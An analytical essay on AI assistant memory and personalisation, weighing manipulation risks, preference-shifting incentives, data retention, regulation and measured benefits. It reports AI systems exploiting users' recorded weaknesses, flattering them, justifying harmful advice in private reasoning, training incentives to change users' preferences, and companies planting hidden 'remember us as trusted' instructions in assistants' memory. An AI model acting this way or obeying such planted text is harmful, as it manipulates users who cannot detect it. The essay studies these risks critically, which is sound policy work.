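Better testing might also show a need for more personalisation. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) found that a grader given a user's circumstances rated answers as less safe than a grader without that information, especially for vulnerable users. Including the details people would realistically mention in a question improved the scores slightly. Some unsafe answers may therefore come from a model having too little information about its user, and limiting memory would make those answers worse.

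### What the company knows and the user can't see

1. Over months of use, an assistant collects evidence of a person's weaknesses.
2. The company can use that evidence to influence the person, who can't see when it does so.
3. People can't resist or consent to influence that they can't detect.
4. Therefore, companies should not be free to use this information however they like.

Ireri (2025), in *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember*, points out that hardly anyone knows another person across a whole lifetime, which limits the influence any one individual can have. Hanne's doctor, manager and sister each know part of her life, but her assistant may know all three parts. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalisation but acknowledges that a model could learn which arguments, emotional appeals and framings best overcome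 a particular person's resistance.

Social media offers a precedent. In an introduction to Bogen's essay, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner recalls a report that Facebook identified moments when users felt worthless and sold that information to advertisers. Advertisers could then, for example, offer beauty products to a teenage girl who had just deleted a selfie.

The best factual reply is that personal data has added little to AI persuasion in most experiments so far. A technical reply is that companies can show users what an assistant has stored. CJR, a US magazine about journalism, found the phrase "You're in control" five times in OpenAI's documentation on memory. But a list of memories doesn't show how the assistant uses them. Hanne might find the entry about her need for reassurance and still not know whether it affected last night's advice about her savings.

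Asking the model to explain itself may not help. When Williams and colleagues let their manipulative models reason privately before answering, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Disclosure would be more reliable if users could rerun an answer without a particular memory and compare the two versions, though few people would do that often.

### Changing the user to suit the assistant

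1. Developers may train a system to earn high ratings or keep people using it over time.
2. What people want can change, and some wants are easier to satisfy than others.
3. A system can therefore sometimes score better by changing a person than by serving the person's existing wants.
4. Therefore, developers should limit how far they train systems to adapt to people in this way.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate this with a user called Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first one that the system shows him earns a score of −100, but it also turns him into a believer. He then values each further one at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, the total after $n$ steps is

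$$-100 + 100(n - 1) = 100(n - 2)$$

The system makes up its initial loss by the second step and has a net gain from the third. Bob's later satisfaction is real, so his ratings would show no problem. The scores can't be used to decide whether the system should serve the original Bob, who would never have wanted the conspiracy theories, or the new Bob, who always wants them.

Training a system to consider only the near future would prevent this strategy, but not all others. Clickbait, for example, attracts clicks immediately and loses trust later, so ignoring the later effects would increase the incentive to use it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible training goals and found that each either risked rewarding unwanted influence or was too cautious to be practical. Choosing a goal is difficult partly because people want some influence. If the story were about getting Bob to enjoy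 exercise, the numbers could be the same and many people would approve.

Much of the research on this problem concerns recommender systems, which choose posts or videos for each user. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated people whose tastes changed with what they saw. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove their tastes towards a single point, and one that considered only the next choice did so to a lesser degree. The researchers reduced the effect by penalising changes that would not have happened under random recommendations. They noted that nobody had yet measured how much such unwanted influence occurs in practice.

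Experiments with real people have had mixed results. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned 4,965 US users of X to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, but didn't change which party they identified with. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, partly because users kept following the accounts the algorithm had led them to.

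YouTube's recommendations seem to matter less. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu et al., 2025) detected no short-term polarising effect among nearly 9,000 people shown politically slanted recommendations. It couldn't rule out slower effects or effects on a small vulnerable group. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2024) concluded that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences.

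This evidence applies only partly to assistants. The experiment on X shows that a feed can change people's views, but not that it changed them to make users easier to satisfy. Asking an assistant to fix a spreadsheet also gives it less opportunity to shape someone's tastes than scrolling gives a feed. But an assistant writes its own material, can answer objections and may remember preferences for longer. In Hosseinmardi's study, YouTube's sidebar recommendations stopped reflecting a partisan preference after about 30 videos, whereas a saved memory can last until someone deletes it.

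The closest evidence on assistants comes from the four-week British trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which a relationship-seeking manner increased people's interest in future AI companionship. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. But the researchers assigned the assistant's manner at random rather than fitting it to each person, and memory had less effect than manner. The trial therefore gives more support to limits on how developers train an assistant to behave than to limits on what it remembers.

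### When restraint costs a company users

1. Users prefer assistants that know them well or agree with them.
2. A company that limits these features alone will lose users to rivals that don't.
3. Therefore, limits will last only if they apply to every company.

Suppose two companies have 50 million users each, and either would lose 5 million by adopting a limit alone. If both adopt it, neither loses anyone. But each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so both may refuse even if both think the limit is wise. Bogen considers voluntary efforts a failed strategy, because engagement is still central to how social media companies rank posts, despite years of research on alternatives and pressure from their own staff.

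The argument is weakest on how many users a company would lose by limiting personalisation. Memory didn't make the assistant more appealing in Kirk and colleagues' trial. It may matter more for practical tasks, but a company could probably drop some uses of memory without losing many users. Claude attracted a surge of new users in early 2026 even though it leaves sensitive topics out of memory by default.

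The argument is stronger for flattery and warmth, which people do tend to choose. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. Competition could explain this trend, but so could developers copying one another's methods.

Limits that apply to every company can also distort competition. A rule against collecting new personal data would do little harm to a company that already held years of users' emails and searches, but a newcomer could not catch up.

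### Data that outlast their purpose

1. Companies can keep what people tell an assistant for years.
2. Later models may infer more from the same records, and later managers may want to use them differently.
3. Users can't reliably take the information back.
4. Therefore, limits should apply when a company collects data, before anyone knows how it will use them.

Bogen expects young companies that need money for computing to look for new ways to profit from the user data they have collected. For example, when people confided in ChatGPT in 2024, it had no ads, but OpenAI can now use memories to help select them.

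Even a small yearly risk adds up. If there were a 3% chance each year that a company would leak a record or put it to an unwelcome use (an invented figure), the chance over ten years would be

$$1 - 0.97^{10} \approx 26\%$$

Deleting the record after one year would keep the risk at 3%.

"Irreversible" is too strong a word for most stored data. Most memories are stored outside the model, so a company can delete them or set them to expire, and many facts, such as last year's travel plans, lose their value with age. But a leaked diagnosis can't be taken back, and deletion can't undo influence that has already happened, as the lasting effects of X's feed suggest.

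### Three levels of control

In 2024, before most of today's memory features existed, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, proposed dividing decisions about personalisation among three levels:

- The law sets the outer limit. Nobody may personalise a model to produce child abuse material or incite genocide.
- Within the law, each company sets its own rules. One might let users create an assistant with far-left or far-right views, while another might allow only more centrist ones.
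- Users decide everything else, such as the reading level, the style and what the assistant remembers.

A lower level can't override a higher one. Hanne could ask for blunt answers, but she couldn't use her settings to get around the company's rules on hate speech.

The proposal is a sensible way to handle harm to other people, its main concern, but it works less well for harm to the user. Kirk and colleagues leave decisions about memory to users because memory creates few risks for others, yet later experiments found that it can make the advice a user receives more sycophantic. The middle level also relies on companies to restrain themselves, which is difficult if they lose users as a result. Legislators could solve this by moving particular uses of personal data to the top level, as New York and California have begun to do for children.

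### Limits on data, purposes, topics or users

The table shows how four kinds of limit would affect two entries in Hanne's memory. The rules are examples, and real ones could be stricter or looser.

| Limit on | Example of a rule | Her peanut allergy | Her need for reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Store only what users state, and delete it after a year | The assistant forgets it unless she repeats it | The company can't store it, because she never stated it |
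| Purposes | Use memories to help the user, never to sell | The assistant can use it for recipes but not for ads | It can affect the tone of an answer but not a sales pitch |
| Topics | Store nothing about health | The company can't store it | The entry stays, unless the rule also covers personality |
| Users | Switch memory off for under-18s | No change, because she is an adult | No change |

Limits on data give the best protection against future uses, since nobody can misuse a record that no longer exists. But they remove useful facts along with harmful ones. Limits on how data is used avoid that loss, and Ireri considers the separate project memories in ChatGPT and Claude a promising example. Such limits are hard to enforce, because an outsider can't easily tell which memories influenced an answer or an ad.

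It is hard to define which topics an assistant shouldn't remember. OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information "such as" health details, but Ireri objects that it didn't make clear what else counts as sensitive. Dash and colleagues' study of real memories showed that the training didn't fully work either.

Limits for minors protect people who may find it hardest to judge the risks. The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death alleges that ChatGPT's memory "stockpiled intimate personal details" and built a psychological profile that kept him using the chatbot. Ireri acknowledges that proving a memory feature caused such harm is difficult. Age limits also require age checks and do not protect vulnerable adults.

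### Ban, default or disclosure?

The argument from unequal knowledge supports a narrow ban. Companies should not be allowed to sell something or prolong a conversation by exploiting a weakness that an assistant has recorded or inferred. Users can't detect this and can't protect themselves by reading the assistant's list of memories about them. The evidence that exploiting weaknesses this way works is still weak, but users gain almost nothing from the practice, so a ban doesn't need strong evidence. The EU's AI Act already covers the worst cases.

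Stored data can last a long time, which is a better reason for cautious defaults. Companies could delete old memories automatically and keep sensitive topics and advertising uses off until the user turns them on. Someone who wants an assistant with a ten-year memory could still have one, and would be accepting a risk that is fairly easy to explain.

For now, the arguments about testing and changing preferences support only disclosure. Companies should publish the results of safety tests run with and without memories, and measure whether long-term users' preferences diverge from those of similar people who use the assistant less. A ban on changing preferences would also stop a tutor from getting a pupil interested in chemistry. Bad results could justify stricter rules.

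Competition is a reason to put worthwhile limits into law or a shared standard, especially limits that a company would lose users by adopting alone. It doesn't show that any particular use of data is harmful.

In *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy*, a report for the US think tank ITIF, Castro (2026) recommends that policymakers strengthen transparency, accountability and user control rather than constrain personalisation. Ireri treats transparency and consent as the minimum. These aren't enough to address hidden exploitation. Hanne could read a notice that an assistant may use her profile to sell her things and still not know which late-night recommendation had relied on that profile.

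## Do user benefit and autonomy count against limits?

Limits on personalisation can deprive users of benefits. In trials, personalisation has improved teaching and made answers to health questions more helpful, usually using only a small amount of relevant information about the user. Defenders of personalisation add that adults should decide what an assistant knows about them and how it talks to them. Both arguments are strong objections to banning memory, but much weaker objections to banning uses of memory that people can't see.

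### Measured benefits

The best evidence comes from a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 770 students who had the same lessons and the same AI tutor. For half of them, chosen at random, software picked practice problems to suit each student, judging progress from conversations with the tutor and changes to their code. The rest worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard.

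In a written exam without devices, the first group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, enough to lift an average student above about 56% of the class. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Both groups solved about the same number of problems, and the researchers think the gain came from students' extra time and effort. Longer sessions probably meant more learning here, though they are a bad sign when a companion app uses emotional appeals to keep a user who has said goodbye.

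Apart from a survey at the start, the software relied on students' work in the course. It didn't need information about their politics or friendships. Some gains need no information about individuals. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), which covered 7,200 students, found that AI tools instructors had designed for their own courses raised exam results. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial by Google and the education company Eedi with 165 British pupils, found that an AI tutor did at least as well as human tutors. However, human tutors checked every message the AI drafted, and the trial didn't test whether remembering a pupil helps.

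A little medical background made AI answers to health questions much more useful. *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (Sayres, Chen and colleagues, 2026) paired 2,257 questions with anonymised medical records. Gemini answered with no record, with a short summary of the person's details, conditions and medications, or with full clinical notes, which averaged more than 10,000 words. Clinicians rated the answers to 95 of the questions for helpfulness on a scale from −1 to 1. The average rating was 0.13 without a record, 0.53 with the summary and 0.49 with the full notes.

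The researchers work for Google. The clinicians could see the record while they rated the answers, so a general answer was likely to look worse. No patient acted on the advice. The record also caused some errors. When asked how to treat skin redness, the model considered only conditions already in the person's history and didn't suggest seeing a doctor. It also invented mammogram results when asked about ones that weren't in the summary.

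Better answers don't always lead to better health. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a review, describes a study in which AI-personalised messages didn't improve people's weight or physical activity any more than fixed messages did. In another trial, 12.6% of people in an AI-led diabetes prevention programme met a combined target for weight loss and exercise, compared with 12.4% of those with human coaches. This suggests AI can replace some coaching, but the trial didn't isolate the effect of personalisation.

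Disabled users may have the most to gain from personalisation. According to *Transforming Speech-Language Pathology with AI*, speech recognition works better for people with speech disorders when developers adapt it to such speech. In *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025), Weinberg, who has a speech impairment and types to communicate, recorded his side of conversations for seven months, trained a model on this data and used its suggestions for three months. The model could finish sentences that mixed English with Argentine Spanish much as he would have.

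He averaged 41.7 words a minute with the suggestions and 31.4 without, but speeds varied widely and he accepted suggestions in only 153 of 6,564 messages. He also began to censor himself because he didn't want the model to learn his swearing or his darker jokes. It sometimes suggested that he mention his religious background when introducing himself to other academics. This is one person's experience, but it shows why someone might want a very personal assistant and what the drawbacks can be.

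There is less evidence on everyday work. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026), people generally preferred workplace messages that sounded like them, though some found those versions too excited and chose generic ones. The study measured these preferences but not whether people saved time.

### Which kinds of personalisation people accept

Surveys usually ask whether people want personalisation, without saying how the assistant would learn about them. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 530 people from 52 countries about six ways an assistant could do this. The table shows the paper's regression estimates of average agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100, that each method would be useful, leave the person in control and feel comfortable.

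| What the assistant learns from | Useful | In control | Comfortable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions the user writes | 77 | 74 | 77 |
| The user's ratings of answers | 74 | 70 | 75 |
| All past chats | 71 | 58 | 62 |
| Age, gender and similar details | 64 | 58 | 60 |
| Mood, personality or mental health | 56 | 47 | 47 |
| Facial expressions and eye movements, through a camera | 41 | 34 | 32 |

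The first two methods, which require the user to do something, averaged 74.2 across all three questions, while the other four averaged 52.5. People thought an assistant that learns from past chats would be nearly as useful as one that follows written instructions, but they felt much less in control of it. Most memory features that companies have added since 2024 are of this less popular kind.

Among the same people, the share who asked for personalised guidance when describing their ideal assistant rose from 42.2% to 49.8% over two years, so demand is real and growing.

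They also compared four versions of a small open model without knowing which was which. After seeing one answer from each, they chose the version trained on their own ratings 31.8% of the time, the one trained on everybody's ratings combined 28.5%, the unadapted model 22%, and the one given a description of the user 17.7%. The last did worst partly because its answers were shorter. Commercial products also use written profiles, but with much stronger models, so they may do better.

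Training on ratings made the models slightly more sycophantic, and people rewarded the sycophancy. But they rewarded specific, concrete answers about twice as strongly. A developer could therefore give people much of what they like about personalisation without flattering them.

### Whose values are the default?

Every assistant has defaults that somebody chose. Kirk and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers typically relied on feedback from fewer than 100 people, who followed guidelines written by a few researchers. They called this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". When researchers asked an early OpenAI system, WebGPT, what a wedding looks like, its answer put Western and American customs first. If an assistant adapted to its users, someone in Lagos or Jaipur would need to correct this default only once instead of every time.

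On this pluralist view, refusing to adapt leaves the makers' values in place for everyone, including people the makers never consulted, so it isn't a neutral choice.

Sam Altman made a version of this argument in August 2025, when he said that ChatGPT should have a "middle stance" by default and that users should be able to "push it pretty far", according to CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026). His examples were a "super woke" assistant and a conservative one.

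The argument works well for customs, tone and moral outlook, where reasonable people differ, but not for factual questions such as whether freezing kills salmonella. Political questions that mix values with facts fall in between. On these, an assistant could respect a user's outlook while still giving the other side's best evidence. Altman's remark leaves open the important question of whether "pretty far" would include omitting that evidence.

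A partisan assistant may also have more influence than a neutral one. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 people talked to assistants with assigned opinions and personalities. People consistently preferred assistants that shared their opinions, and found them more trustworthy, competent and persuasive. Matching the assistant's personality to the user's had little or no effect. If someone chooses a like-minded assistant, it may therefore be more able to persuade them on other subjects too.

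Developers could also make defaults less narrow by collecting ratings from more people. In the blind test, training on each person's own ratings improved scores by only 1.46 points out of 100 over training on the pooled ratings of a varied group. This evidence is limited because the pool included the test participants' own ratings, and a high average score can hide a minority whom the model serves badly. But it suggests that developers could fix much of the problem without keeping a profile of any user.

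### The freedom to trade privacy for usefulness

Castro, the president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), argues in the foundation's May 2026 report that people need "practical autonomy" as well as the freedom from influence and data collection that critics usually mean by autonomy. Practical autonomy is the ability to act on their choices when they face far more information than they can read. An assistant that remembers a diet, a disability or a way of working helps with that, and the user can still reject its suggestions.

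Castro therefore concludes that governments should "regulate harmful outcomes, not memory, learning, or personalization itself". Constant requests for permission would make tools tedious and leave people less able to use them as they wish. Castro also points out that many people who say in surveys that they worry about privacy still use personalised services, and pay for some of them. Earlier alarm about loyalty cards and radio tags in shops faded as people found these technologies useful.

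ITIF describes itself as an independent nonprofit, but Castro's report doesn't name the institute's funders, so a reader can't tell from the report whether they include companies that sell personalised assistants.

Some of the evidence does not fully support the conclusions. Castro argues that the GDPR reduced investment in European start-ups and strengthened large platforms. The evidence cited for the first claim is an earlier report that Castro co-wrote, and for the second it is a study of a privacy change that Apple made. Continued use of a service is also a poor measure of whether people consent to everything it does. Someone may value ChatGPT's answers without knowing that it wrote most of its memories unasked.

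Still, the core of the argument is sound. The law usually lets people take larger risks with their money and health than most of them take with an assistant's memory. Castro also accepts rules against deception, manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable users, so the narrow ban on exploiting recorded weaknesses is compatible with this view. The disagreement is over when rules should take effect. A rule about outcomes applies only after somebody has noticed the harm, and an assistant may influence one person's decision without leaving any visible sign.

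### The protests over GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. They described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute therapist, and GPT-5 as cold. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users, then announced in early 2026 that developers would lose access to it in February, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026).

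The protesters objected for several reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found signs of emotional attachment in 402 (27%). Other posts came from people who had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building their work around it. Paying customers complained that OpenAI had taken away their choice of tool, and one compared the company to a tyrannical parent pulling away a child's plate. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which covers a much larger set of posts, also found complaints about short notice and replacements that weren't ready.

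Defenders of autonomy see the removal of GPT-4o as a clear case of a company overriding adults who knew what they wanted. Critics see the protests against it as a warning. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who argued that a model built for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal. OpenAI had also withdrawn a flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

Both sides have a point. Attachment by itself doesn't show that a preference is mistaken, since people also protest when a good doctor leaves. But a strong protest doesn't show that the model was good for them either, and we can't tell from the posts what the many users who didn't protest thought.

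The case is mostly about personality. People felt that they had lost someone, even though changing the model doesn't have to erase ChatGPT's memories. Longer notice and a period when both the old and new models were available would have addressed many of the complaints, without anyone having to decide whether the attachments were healthy.

### A savings plan and a weekend away

Respecting a person's wishes is harder when they conflict. Suppose Hanne tells her assistant in January that she wants to save $300 a month, and asks it to challenge her about unplanned spending. One night in May, after an argument at work, she asks it to book a $900 weekend in Lisbon.

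An assistant without memory would simply help. One that had learned to please her might add that she deserves a break after such a week. A third might answer:

```
This would use up three months of saving. In January you
asked me to point that out. Do you still want to book it?
```

If Hanne says yes, the assistant books the trip. This answer uses more personal information than the first and is more candid than the second. Similarly, personalised advisers in some experiments challenged the user's framing more often. By reminding her, the assistant respects both her request in January and her decision in May. Blocking the purchase would go too far, because she may have changed her mind for a good reason, such as needing the weekend more than the money.

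But ratings record only what people want in the moment. If Hanne gives a thumbs-up that night, it may well go to the assistant that told her she deserved a break, since people tend to rate flattery highly. Asking people for their priorities doesn't fully solve this. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 people said mattered to them with how they rated 29,347 answers. Features the survey hadn't covered, such as length and formatting, predicted the ratings at least as well as rough measures of the qualities it had covered.

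Some people want candour and recognise it, though. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people pick an assistant, those who chose the challenging one were more likely than those who chose the flattering one to say that it gave the most objective advice. A developer could ask users to make that choice when they are calm and then keep to it, as the third assistant does.

Suppose the assistant suggested Lisbon because a hotel chain had paid it to, and picked that night because Hanne is described in her profile as looking for reassurance. She agreed to a memory, but not to being influenced in this way. Outsiders can also misuse a memory that the user accepted in good faith. CJR reports that Microsoft's security researchers found 31 companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons for assistants to remember the companies as trusted sources or recommend their products first. The autonomy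 argument doesn't support this kind of influence, because the user never had a chance to accept or refuse it.

It also doesn't cover people who never choose. The users Altman describes can push the default, but an assistant that learns from past chats may also drift towards a user's politics without being asked. From the outside, it would look the same as a partisan assistant that the user had chosen.

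Some of the harm also falls on other people. If an assistant always takes Hanne's side, her colleague has to deal with someone who is surer of being right and less willing to apologise. Her chats also contain facts about her sister and her manager, who didn't agree to this. Hanne's freedom to take risks with her own information doesn't settle what an assistant may keep about them. Weinberg went back to an ordinary notes app when he wanted to complain about a neighbour, so that no record would remain, but few users will be as careful.

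### Remedies that keep the choice

Some measures reduce the risks without taking personalisation away from people who want it. The table compares three of these with two restrictions.

| Measure | What it improves | What it costs users | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in for inferred traits and sensitive topics | People who never open the settings reveal less | One decision, and a less helpful assistant until they make it | People may agree without understanding the effects |
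| Portability | A user can leave a bad assistant more easily | Very little | The new company gets the same facts and the same mistakes |
| Memory on the user's own device | The company has less to leak, sell or hand to a court | Possibly weaker answers | The notes can still make the model too agreeable |
| Ban on using recorded weaknesses to sell or to prolong chats | Hidden exploitation becomes unlawful | Almost nothing they would ask for | Breaches are hard to detect |
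| Ban on storing health information | Fewer sensitive records exist | Safer recipes and better health answers | The model can still infer illness from other chats |

A company could get opt-in consent without the constant prompts that Castro objects to by asking once when the user sets up the assistant, and again if it wants to use the data for something new, such as choosing ads. The PRISM-X survey suggests that the assistant could use instructions people write themselves by default, but use conclusions about their mood or personality only if they clearly agree.

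Castro also supports portability, and import tools already provide some of it. Portability does more for competition than for privacy or candour, because a profile that leads one assistant to flatter the user will have the same effect in a new one.

How much privacy a user gains from keeping memory on the device depends on where the model runs. If the notes are on Hanne's phone but the model is in a data centre, the phone still has to send the relevant notes with each question. If the model also runs on the phone, nothing needs to leave it, but the model has to be small. Weinberg's team tried small models that could run on a device but chose a larger one in the cloud, partly because one of the small ones wrote much less coherently after training. Better small models may remove this drawback, but they wouldn't have stopped the suggestions about his religion, which came from using a true fact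 in the wrong setting.

The measured benefits count most against the last restriction in the table, a ban on storing health information, because it would remove the kind of background that made Gemini's answers more helpful. But clinicians found answers based on a short summary about as helpful as answers based on thousands of words of notes, so limiting an assistant to the information a task needs might make its answers only slightly less helpful to patients.

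The ban on exploiting weaknesses is the easiest restriction to reconcile with autonomy. A hotel chain could still advertise Lisbon to Hanne, and she could still go. The chain would lose only the option of having her assistant wait to suggest the trip until a night when she was likely to give in.
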